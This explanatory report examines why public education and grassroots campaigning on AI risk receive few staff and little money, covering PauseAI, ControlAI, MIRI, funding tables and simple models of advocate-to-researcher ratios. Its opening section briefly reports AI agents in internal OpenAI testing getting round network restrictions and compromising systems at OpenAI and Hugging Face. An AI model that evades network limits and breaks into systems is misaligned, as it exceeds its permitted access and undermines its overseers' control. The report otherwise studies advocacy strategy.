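# Public education and grassroots campaigning on AI risk: why there is little of it, whom it reaches and who does it

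## What public-facing work on AI risk consists of

AI risk, as campaigners use the term, is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction, because people lose control of it or somebody misuses it. Those who take the risk seriously point out that the leading AI companies say they are trying to build systems more capable than humans across the board ("superintelligence") and do not claim to know how to control them. They also expect AI to speed up its own development, which would leave less time to notice mistakes. The prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have warned of the danger. Part of the worry became concrete in July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging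 Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The incident was far less serious than extinction, and people disagree about how much it shows about that risk.

Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, disagrees with the whole premise, as do many economists. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic objects that climate-style protest is premature because AI risk lacks the kind of scientific consensus that exists for climate change. The protest network PauseAI claims in its *Theory of Change* that 86% of AI researchers think the problem of controlling AI is real and important. Both claims can be true, since a researcher can think a problem is important without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

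### Four kinds of work

Technical research tries to make AI systems safer or to measure how dangerous they are. For example, the French think tank CeSIA is working with the European Union's AI Office on tests of whether a model manipulates people in harmful ways.

Insider policy work consists of research, drafting and briefings for officials and legislators. In May 2026, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a draft international agreement on AI modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), which draws on Agence France-Presse material.

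Public education explains AI risk to a general audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI did this with their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Grassroots campaigning means organising ordinary citizens to act together. In November 2026 PauseAI's British group led hundreds of people through London to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI.

Public-facing work consists of public education and grassroots campaigning, both of which address citizens directly. The same activity can be public-facing or not, depending on its audience. A documentary is public education when shown in a cinema, but closer to insider work when campaigners show it to legislators, as the title of PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* suggests they may have done. Meetings with politicians can also be either kind of work. PauseAI US trains volunteers to visit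 their own representatives, and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails. A policy expert brings knowledge to such a meeting, while a volunteer mostly shows that a voter cares enough to turn up, so the volunteer's visit is grassroots campaigning as well as lobbying.

The kinds of work also support each other. At a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026, some of the roughly 150 demonstrators carried placards with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

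People at an AI protest may have concerns other than AI risk in the sense above. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London march in February 2026, describes one camp that fears for humanity's survival and another that objects to harms already under way. PauseAI organised the march jointly with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. A founding director of PauseAI Australia has estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. This is one volunteer's guess about one country, but it suggests that protest headcounts can overstate how many people were moved by the extinction argument.

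A handful of organisations come up again and again:

- PauseAI is an international federation of volunteer groups that wants a global halt to frontier AI development until it is safe and under democratic control; Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.
- PauseAI US is a separate legal entity under Holly Elmore, as Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, took care to point out, and the international body has since formally withdrawn its endorsement of her leadership, as the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records.
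- ControlAI briefs politicians on the danger of losing control of advanced AI and campaigns for limits on its development.
- The Center for AI Safety is an American nonprofit that does research and in 2023 gathered the signatures of hundreds of scientists and executives under a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- The Future of Life Institute, also a nonprofit, publishes open letters, among them a call for a ban on superintelligence that passed 100,000 signatures.
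- MIRI began as a technical research institute and now also writes for the public and drafts policy.

### Why "advocacy" is a confusing word

Much of the discussion about these activities calls most of them "advocacy". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people in the field in 2025, mainly in Britain, and defined advocacy as any activity aimed at influencing decisions in political, economic and social institutions. The definition is reasonable but broad. It covers lobbying a minister, writing policy recommendations and marching past a company's offices. These activities need different people and budgets, and evidence that one of them works is little reason to think the others do. BlueDot Impact also noted that people who call their work advocacy may meet pushback or dislike the label. If so, some people who write policy recommendations probably do not consider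 themselves advocates.

Figures are easy to misapply under these conditions. A 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every advocate. Its summary applies the ratio to AI safety in the United States, but its body applies it to AI governance, a narrower field that excludes technical researchers. The author uses the ratio to argue for more conversations with senior policymakers. Someone else could use it to argue for street protest, but readers would need to know whom the original count treated as an advocate before the ratio could support either case.

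Claims about what is missing also refer to different kinds of work, so one can accept any of them and reject the rest. BlueDot Impact's interviewees mostly wanted more work aimed at the public. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots and communications advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group, and the organisations in the roundup mostly wrote their own entries, which were not verified. The CeSIA essay also describes a shortage of people in advocacy, but by advocacy it chiefly means talking to the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers.

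### Two routes to lower risk

This work can make AI systems safer only by changing what governments or companies do, and its supporters describe two ways that could happen.

One kind of public-facing work is persuading decision-makers directly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes this as a "belief funnel" with several levels. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people see a large problem. At level 1 she is convinced of it herself, at level 2 she actively pushes for safety, and at level 3 she does so even when it requires sacrifice or leaves her isolated. The paper estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author has met in international forums have not reached level 0. It also estimates that a single meeting persuades hardly anyone, and that people come round when they hear the same message repeatedly from sources that seem independent.

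The subject rarely comes up in written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In a search of 1,534 submissions, "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word search misses submissions that describe the danger in other terms, so the counts are probably too low, but differences in wording are unlikely to account for the gap between 518 and 15.

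The other route is to work through voters, so that politicians who may already agree risk losing votes if they do nothing. Two PauseAI leaders, da Rui and Fournes, make this argument most fully in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine an expert from ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and her constituents write to her about other things. If she had spent the past six months hearing from voters who care about AI risk and would remember it at the next election, they argue, she could act on the same briefing.

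The story is invented, but da Rui and Fournes also give a real case. By their account, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Several of BlueDot Impact's interviewees also named weak public support as one of the main obstacles to meaningful policy. A politician who says she needs public support may mean it or may be politely declining, and these reports don't show which.

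Whether the routes depend on each other matters a lot for funding decisions. The CeSIA essay treats them as mostly independent, in which case persuading officials could work without a movement behind it. Da Rui and Fournes think each needs the other. They say an international pause requires a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and the capacity to act when an event suddenly makes a pause possible. PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the capacity to act, and leaves elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy organisations.

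Da Rui and Fournes also note that governments reached international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency demanding them, which is awkward for their own view. They reply that companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI than they ever had with cloning. That seems right, but it does not show that public pressure would be enough to outweigh those incentives. The head of a think tank that briefs policymakers thinks the belief funnel has barely started, while the leaders of a volunteer movement think voters are what is missing. Both may be right, but each is also describing the work for which their own organisation seeks support.

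### Moyer's four roles

Campaigners often describe this division of labour with a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American Quaker activist who died in 2002. Moyer had been a leader in several movements, including the one against nuclear power, and later studied social movement theory, as a friend recalls in Waging Nonviolence's *What role were you born to play in social change?* (2016). *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, an extract from Moyer's book, holds that a successful movement needs four roles and that people can play each well or badly. Da Rui and Fournes have sorted the AI risk field into these roles.

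| Role | What it involves, in Moyer's account | How it goes wrong | Whom PauseAI places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Standing for widely shared values from the centre of society | Naive trust in official policy, or automatic obedience | The informed public, science communicators such as Rob Miles, and experts such as Hinton and Bengio |
| Change agent | Educating and organising the majority for the long term | Utopianism, top-down control, single-issue tunnel vision | PauseAI itself |
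| Reformer | Using courts, legislatures and other official channels to turn aims into law | Staff identify with officials more than with the grassroots | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Rebel | Protest and nonviolent direct action that put the issue in the spotlight | Violence, or tactics without a realistic strategy | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

PauseAI does not fit Moyer's change agent role exactly. Moyer lists demonstrations and marches under the rebel, and PauseAI is best known for its protests. Da Rui and Fournes reply that their marches show how large and serious their constituency is and are not a rebellion against the system. Moyer's scheme partly supports them, since he also lists rallies among the reformer's tools, so a tactic alone does not settle the role. But PauseAI has a reason to prefer the milder label, because da Rui and Fournes say that a change agent seen as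 a rebel would lose credibility. Stop AI, a separate group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, fits the rebel role more clearly.

PauseAI also uses "citizen" differently from Moyer. Moyer means a way for activists to behave so that the public sees them as responsible members of society, while da Rui and Fournes mostly mean the public itself and the people who inform it. PauseAI also deliberately organises around one demand, which comes close to promoting a single issue, one of the faults Moyer lists for the change agent.

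The roles describe activities better than organisations. The scheme lists MIRI as a reformer, although two of its researchers wrote the best-known popular book on AI risk. PauseAI says that policy briefings are not the core of its role, yet its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law", which is about right. It helps in asking what a group is trying to do, but it is not evidence that movements with all four roles succeed or that AI risk needs a larger change-agent role.

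### What neglectedness means

The usual case for more public-facing work is that it is neglected, meaning that it has few people and little money relative to what it could use well. Da Rui and Fournes leave out the comparison with what the work could use well when they present PauseAI's small budget as in itself a measure of neglect. A small budget is equally consistent with donors having looked at the work and judged it ineffective.

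Judging whether a neglected field is a good place for the next dollar requires an estimate of its effectiveness as well as its current funding, whatever the shape of its returns. In a simple model, the total benefit of a line of work is *k* ln(*x*), where *x* is the money spent on it so far and *k* measures how effective the work is. The benefit of the next dollar is then *k*/*x*. If public campaigning has a tenth of the money that policy research has, and both have the same *k*, the next dollar does ten times as much good in campaigning. If campaigning also has only a tenth of the *k*, the next dollar does equal good in either field. If campaigning does net harm, *k* is negative, and the next dollar does more harm the smaller the field is. Real returns may follow a different curve, since a movement might achieve almost nothing below some minimum size and a great deal above it.

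Unused capacity is better evidence than a small budget that a group could use more money. Da Rui and Fournes report that around 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month and that newcomers arrive faster than the federation can absorb them, although some chapters have room. If that is accurate, PauseAI could probably gain more active members with more money. How much each additional member lowers the risk is much harder to measure.

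## How large the gap is in people and money

### How many people do this work

The ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every advocate comes from a 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe, who was running the Center for AI Policy at the time, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) doing research on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 FTE doing advocacy, with two half-time workers counted as one FTE. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats these totals. Green-Lowe is confident that the true ratio, on his definitions, is between 3 and 4.

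Green-Lowe used the websites of the relevant organisations he knew of, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers between the two groups according to what their staff did, and support staff according to their organisation's balance of work. He counted anyone who seemed to work on AI only part of the time as half a person.

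Green-Lowe left out technical safety researchers, who would have made the imbalance larger. He also left out government employees, professors with no tie to a policy institute, and organisations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences. Two other exclusions are more debatable. He left out all 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities, because most of their work is forecasting. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, because most of the big donors had turned it down and he expected its staff to need new jobs soon. These two choices affect the ratio somewhat, but researchers would still outnumber advocates by about 4.0 to 1 if all of Epoch's staff counted as researchers, or by about 3.1 to 1 if his own ten counted as advocates instead.

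Green-Lowe thinks the count understates the problem. Britain has many governance researchers whose work is relevant to American policy (32 full-time equivalents at the Centre for the Governance of AI alone), but he knew of no British group of similar size that lobbies Washington.

He did not publish the list behind the count because some organisations keep quiet about their interest in catastrophic risk, but he offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to see it. Outsiders can't check how he classified any particular person, although he says anyone could rebuild the list from public information in a few hours. He also had a stake in the result, because he led an advocacy group that was short of money, and he used the count to argue for moving money and staff into advocacy.

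Counting people by job title may miss advocacy by researchers who also brief officials. To allow for this, Green-Lowe supposes that 200 researchers each spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professionals. That adds the equivalent of 10 full-time advocates and subtracts 20 researchers, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates. He considers these assumptions generous, because a part-time advocate gets little practice at pitching a bill and can't justify paying for a Washington office or an expensive database of congressional staff. If researchers are half as effective per hour, they would have to spend nearly half their working time on advocacy to close the gap, which seems implausible for people whose job is to write papers.

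Green-Lowe's count is less useful for measuring public-facing work. A government relations associate works mainly with legislators' staff, and a communications director may mostly write for journalists or donors. The number of people counted who educate or organise citizens must be smaller than 55.75, but the job titles don't show how much smaller.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gets a little closer, because it lists organisations by name. Stephen McAleese found 45 non-technical organisations around the world with 489 FTE between them, and another 620 FTE or so in technical research. He labelled nine of the 45 organisations "advocacy", and they have 79 FTE in total:

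| Organisation | FTE, as McAleese estimated |
|---|---|
| PauseAI | 20 |
| The Future Society | 18 |
| Future of Life Institute | 10 |
| ControlAI | 10 |
| MIRI | 5 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 |
| CeSIA | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 |
| International AI Governance Alliance | 1 |

The ratio of researchers to advocates in this dataset depends heavily on how one treats the 223 FTE in a middle category called "governance". Without that category, the ratio of staff at research and forecasting groups to staff at advocacy groups is about 2.3 to 1. If everybody outside the advocacy groups counts as a researcher, it is about 5.2 to 1. The governance category includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute, officials whom Green-Lowe would have excluded. His ratio of 3.6 to 1 falls between the two figures, which mildly supports it because McAleese counted different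 organizations in a different way.

Some of the nine groups mostly address officials. Without The Future Society, CeSIA and the one-person alliance, the other groups have 55 full-time-equivalent staff, some of whom brief politicians or draft treaties. A reasonable guess is that a few dozen full-time staff worldwide did public-facing work on AI risk in 2025, or at most about 5% of the people McAleese counted. This leaves out independent film-makers, authors and journalists, who don't appear in a list of organisations, so the true number is probably higher.

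The figure of 20 for PauseAI also looks too high if it means paid staff. The international federation has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, which is less than $10,000 a year for each of 20 workers. McAleese may have included volunteers, or staff of PauseAI US, which has its own budget. Counting volunteers as full-time staff would overstate the hours worked. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British group, estimated in 2026 that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 would reliably turn up to events. At three hours each, 20 volunteers would give 60 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job.

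For his survey, McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated their size from their websites. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed in the survey at 25 FTE, wrote that perhaps a quarter of that work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Another reader objected that the survey covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses academics and Chinese institutes that do similar work under other names. Both problems mostly affect the count of researchers, in opposite directions. Another version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTE, and estimates that the non-technical field grows by about 30% a year. The 2025 totals are therefore probably out of date, though advocacy may not have grown at the same rate as the rest of the field.

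In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA compares McAleese's 45 organisations with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations that had observer status at the UN climate convention in 2025. He admits that the comparison is loose, because the climate observers include industry groups and the environmental movement is more than fifty years old. His estimate for his own country is more informative: he thinks perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI risks, and they do so alongside other work.

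### Whether advocates should outnumber researchers

A ratio of 3.6 to 1 is a problem only if another ratio would be better. Green-Lowe argues that the activity closest to the goal should nearly always have the largest team. In AI governance, he says, that activity is advocacy, because research lowers risk only when somebody persuades a government or company to act on it. His main illustration is a building site, where the benefit of a supporting worker grows with the number of people supported. A surveyor who helps 1,000 workers lay out houses neatly is well worth a salary, but if two friends are building alone, neither should survey full-time. He adds that much governance research is several steps from any decision, because it doesn't discuss a particular law and mainly informs other researchers.

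A small model makes the argument easier to test. Suppose that *C* advocates and *S* researchers add up to a fixed number of people, *N*. Each advocate produces one unit of influence alone, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a share *p*. Total output is

*C*(1 + *pS*).

Replacing *S* with *N* − *C* and setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of advocates:

*C* = (*N* + 1/*p*)/2.

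The best number of advocates is always more than half of *N*. Green-Lowe's two totals add up to 258.25 people. If each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective (*p* = 0.01), the best split is about 179 advocates and 79 researchers, and output rises from about 169 at the present split to 321. If *p* is below about 0.4%, the formula gives more advocates than there are people, so everybody should be an advocate.

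The conclusion that advocates should be the majority comes from the form of the model and doesn't depend on the value of *p*, which is invented here. The part of the output that needs both groups, *pCS*, is largest when the groups are equal in size. In the model, advocates also achieve something without researchers, but researchers achieve nothing without advocates, so the best share of advocates is more than half.

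The model also assumes that a researcher who becomes an advocate is as effective as an existing one. Green-Lowe himself doubts this, because he thinks the best advocates are typically extroverts and few people who choose research are. If a converted researcher is only half as good as an existing advocate, and *p* is still 0.01, the best plan is to convert about 95 of the 202.5 researchers, which raises output from 169 to 214. Advocates would still outnumber researchers, but the gain in output would be about 27% instead of about 90%.

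A different assumption about research can overturn the result. Suppose that output is CᵃSᵇ, where C is the number of advocates and S is the number of researchers, so that each group is useless without the other. Output then rises by roughly *a*% when there are 1% more advocates, and by roughly *b*% when there are 1% more researchers. The best ratio of advocates to researchers is *a*/*b*, which could be anything. If *b* is 3.6 times as large as *a*, the present split is already the best one.

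The disagreement is therefore about how much advocates can do with existing research. The head of CeSIA thinks they can do a lot, and gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. Experts have recommended this precaution against engineered pandemics for years, and even the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but it is still not mandatory. More papers about screening would probably add little, which favours the first model, at least for measures of this kind. But a good policy paper can serve many campaigns, while advocates have to start again with each new legislature.

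On the other side, some readers of his essay doubted that existing safety practices would be enough for more capable systems, and he concedes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. He also warns that advocates who don't test their proposals can lock in the wrong ones. Neither model includes that risk, because in both more advocacy always helps. If research sometimes shows that a campaign is doing harm, then research is worth more than either formula implies.

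He would like there to be one advocate for every researcher, or even three. In the first model, with *p* at 0.01, these ratios give outputs of about 296 and 319, both close to the maximum of 321. If the first model is roughly right, the exact target matters much less than moving away from the present split. The models treat all advocates alike, so they don't indicate whether the additional advocates should lobby officials or organise citizens.

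### How the money is divided

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of the grant figures below come from Longterm Wiki, a website that copies the funder's descriptions of its grants. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* records $23.6 million over two years for MATS, a programme that gives newcomers mentors and training in AI safety research. The website marks this record as having failed a source check, so the figure is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a grant for technical research and a new governance team, and its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records one for a policy think tank. The figures for BlueDot Impact and for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, come from a 2026 appeal to donors that drew on the funder's database.

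| Organisation | Main work | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Technical research | $36.6 million | 2025 grant | |
| FAR.AI | Technical research, some governance | $28.7 million | Three years from 2025 | $9.6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Courses and training | $25.6 million | 2025 grant | |
| MATS | Training researchers | $23.6 million | Two years from 2025 | $11.8 million |
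| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | $11.5 million | Two years from 2025 | $5.8 million |
| PauseAI, without PauseAI US | Grassroots campaigning | Under $0.6 million (whole budget) | Since 2023 | Under $0.2 million |
| PauseAI UK | Grassroots campaigning | £100,000 (whole budget) | One year | £100,000 |

The last two rows overlap because the international federation paid the British group's costs until mid-2026. PauseAI's total spending since 2023 is less than 2.5% of BlueDot Impact's grant. The MATS grant provides about 60 times as much money per year as PauseAI has had.

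The table understates the gap in that it compares grants to the larger organisations, which have other income, with PauseAI's whole budgets. But it also exaggerates the gap, because it sets some of the largest grants in AI safety against one of the poorest campaign groups, and other groups do public-facing work too. ControlAI, for example, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026, which suggests that it wasn't short of donors in the way PauseAI was. A fair measure would add up everything spent on videos, books, journalism and campaigns about AI risk, which the table doesn't do.

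The appeal to donors also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Its author searched 158 grants that the funder made from its AI fund in 2025 for the word "policy" and concluded that only three were for policy work. One of the three, which Open Philanthropy lists at $461,069, went to Training for Good for a fellowship in European technology policy. A commenter pointed out that the search had missed several grants of more than $1 million, to recipients including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, the advocacy group Global Shield and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author accepted the correction and added that they had mainly been looking for groups that US tax law allows to lobby without limit.

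Journalism about AI is a form of public education, so the Tarbell grant is evidence that the funder pays for some public-facing work, at least when professionals do it and it doesn't involve a campaign. The public list may be incomplete. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of donors, uses only Coefficient Giving's public grants and notes that the funder also makes non-public ones, whose total the compiler doesn't know.

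Palisade Research is also hard to classify. One commenter on the appeal counted it among the advocacy groups that struggle for money, yet Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* records two grants from the same funder in 2025, totaling $2.1 million. The grant description covers research on the risks of AI hacking, deception and persuasion, and doesn't mention advocacy. But a group can use its research to persuade people, so a grant's stated purpose doesn't reliably show how much money goes to advocacy.

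### What people in the field say is missing

Staff counts and grants don't show what people working on AI risk would do with more staff or money. BlueDot Impact's interviewees in 2025 mostly wanted more public-facing work, but the interviews don't show how many of their organisations would have moved their own staff or money to it, rather than expecting someone else to pay. BlueDot Impact's answer to whether the field had room for more people was "a definite yes", but it also recruits people into the field.

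The interviewees agreed less about what the public should demand. A British law on AI seemed likely at the time, and some saw a rare chance to pass it while the government was worried about catastrophic risk. Others feared that pushing for it would use up political goodwill on a weak law, or would make the UK's AI Security Institute lose its privileged access to companies' models. Most still thought that more public support for treating AI risk as a priority would help, even if it wasn't tied to a specific law. Some warned against rallying people behind a narrow policy without considering how it would affect others in the field.

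They also described a lack of coordination. Groups kept in touch through chats, monthly meetings and chance conversations, but most didn't know what the others were doing. One group could pay for an expensive poll on attitudes to AI while others ran public campaigns without knowing the results existed, so polling was wasted or duplicated. Groups sometimes made incompatible requests to government. One interviewee said this gave officials the impression that civil society couldn't agree on what it wanted, which made it easier for them to do nothing.

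More money would not automatically fix this and could make it worse if each new group made a new demand. The head of CeSIA makes a similar complaint about the field internationally, and says industry lobbyists have it easier because they all want less regulation. He points to the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to make a single demand, and thinks the choice of demand may matter less than agreeing on one. That seems too strong, because a popular demand that didn't reduce the risk would waste the effort of everyone who joined. But poor coordination among existing campaigners probably explains some of the apparent shortage of them.

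*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that AI safety leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities, which is consistent with the interviews. This is decent evidence that senior people no longer see technical research as the only thing that matters. It is weak evidence that they want more public campaigning, because the three priorities cover nearly everything in Green-Lowe's count, including the researchers he thinks there are too many of. Leaders who wanted more policy analysts could have given the same answer as those who wanted more community organisers.

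### Funding in late 2026

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American group that campaigns on child safety, workers and safeguards for the public, and also does some work to raise awareness of AI risk. The gift is more than thirty times what PauseAI has spent since 2023. Humans First Action, a conservative populist group, held town hall meetings in ten cities across six states. Both groups speak to ordinary citizens about AI and have more reach than PauseAI could afford. Whether they narrow the gap depends on whether one counts campaigns that aren't mainly about catastrophic risk. It is one concern among several for Public First Action, and Humans First Action talks mostly about the economy, families and the power of technology executives.

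Around the end of 2025 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was hiring a programme officer to build up "the strategic communications capacity of the AI governance field". The person hired could fund public education or help think tanks explain themselves better to officials, so the advertisement is a hopeful but inconclusive sign for those who want more public-facing work.

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller donors, is closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. That is slightly less than Redwood Research's 2025 grant alone. The new fund started with about $1 million and plans to concentrate on technical safety and governance. According to the same source, its managers expect a lot of philanthropic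 money to reach the field soon and think too few organisations are ready to use it.

PauseAI says it can absorb money quickly, but the new fund is a poor match for its needs. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* offers existing organisations money for new projects, usually between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, whereas PauseAI mainly needs money to keep paying its existing staff. Da Rui and Fournes put the minimum at $300,000 a year, which would keep the executive team and two training conferences going. With about $1 million a year they would hire a policy director, two more regional organisers and a fundraiser, so that losing one grant would no longer mean closing PauseAI. With $3.5 million they would also pay for advertising and increase support for national chapters about tenfold. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the present resources would produce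 a large and effective movement in under two years, but he is asking for the money, and PauseAI has not yet produced such a movement.

PauseAI UK had to raise its own money from July 2026, when support from the international federation was due to end. In June a reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether this meant the group had a month to raise £25,000, about three months' costs. In July the group reported on its fundraising page that it had enough money for about three months at minimal spending and had raised £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members. That is roughly £6,500 a month, which would cover most of its normal monthly costs of about £8,300. Nobody had yet made an offer through the page itself.

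In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that the international federation's money would last until October. It isn't publicly clear whether the federation has raised enough to continue. Further protests under the PauseAI name wouldn't show that it has, because volunteers can organise a march even if the federation has stopped paying its staff.

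## Why money and staff went elsewhere

People offer several explanations for the gap, some with much better evidence than others. The early norm against outreach is well documented because people argued about it on public forums, and the American tax rules are public. Funders' reasons are much harder to establish because few funders have published them, so most accounts come from campaigners they turned down.

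### The early norm against outreach

People who worried about AI risk discussed it openly. Before 2022, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a book about it and talked about it on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Yudkowsky had talked about it on Sam Harris's. But those building the field mostly tried to recruit researchers, and many people in it thought larger-scale outreach would do harm.

A debate in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, shows this attitude. Thomas Larsen and two co-authors posted a proposal on the forum LessWrong titled "Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time". Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The three estimated that about 80% of these researchers were working directly on the technical problem, and thought that half of all alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous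 AI instead.

Their main argument is that delaying dangerous AI gives every researcher more time. If *N* researchers have *t* years left before it arrives, one more researcher of average ability adds *t* years of work, while a delay of *d* years adds *Nd*. Buying time is therefore better whenever *d* is greater than *t*/*N*. With 300 researchers and ten years left (both figures are invented), a delay of about 12 days would add as much work as one more researcher. But an attempt that accidentally brought dangerous AI forward by 12 days would lose about ten years of work.

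Most of the critics thought such mistakes were likely. A researcher at an AI company had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI risk, and thought only two gave an argument without clear flaws. The researcher guessed that perhaps 50 people in the world could do it, and concluded that mass outreach would mostly spread false beliefs that happened to favour caution. Another participant feared that people who spent most of their time on political advocacy would stop thinking clearly and be tempted to exaggerate or lie, although he also thought that buying time might be the best use of his own effort. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, told Larsen that it was better to find the people who had to make particular decisions and talk to them than to start a giant political movement. Wentworth also pointed to Elon Musk, who had come to believe in the danger and responded by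 helping to found OpenAI.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA says the prevailing view in 2022 was that outreach backfires when done badly, and that people would do it badly. He thinks this was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time. Not everyone agreed, since readers gave the proposal 101 points, far more than the posts around it. Most of the proposals were for outreach to AI researchers and companies, and people who thought it too risky to approach AI researchers in large numbers were unlikely to pay for campaigns aimed at the general public.

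A month later Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about extinction had mostly "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down, and that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on it. She had spent months asking people why. Some told her that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Others didn't want to antagonise friends who worked at AI companies, or thought it practically impossible to convince AI professors of the risk, let alone the public.

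She also suspected less admirable motives: people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what advanced AI might bring, found building minds fascinating, or disliked conflict and didn't want to sound like Luddites. She thought the field applied a double standard, because it was enthusiastic about tackling enormous technical difficulties but resigned to political ones. Grace warned that hers was only one person's view of a large community. Her essay is good evidence that these reasons circulated, but it can't show how much each mattered.

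The norm weakened in 2023. ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, and MIRI credits it with setting off much of the later conversation about AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too short. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. The attention made some people in the field uneasy, and one worried that the outreach had succeeded too early.

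MIRI changed its priorities that year. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public and policymakers had become much more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described "broad public communication and policy change" as the new top priority. In May MIRI (2024) confirmed that policy, communications and technical governance research now came before technical alignment research, a field it had helped to found. One reader of Bourgon's update objected that MIRI would probably gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical work.

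The norm probably explains why the field had so few campaigners in 2022. It explains less well why PauseAI still had so little money in 2026, three years after the open letters. If the norm had been the main obstacle, more of the money would probably have moved to campaigning by now, although organisations take time to grow and some grantmakers may still hold the older view.

### Few funders, who say little about their reasons

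A handful of donors pay for most of this work, so the views of a few grantmakers matter a great deal. Coefficient Giving is not opposed to advocacy in principle. In August 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington on AI policy.

Asya Bergal of the funder Coefficient Giving argued in 2026 that many new recruits to research organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that train and recruit other people. Her argument shows that people at the funder are willing to rank other work above research. She was not arguing for campaigning, though the head of CeSIA would add advocacy to the work she recommended.

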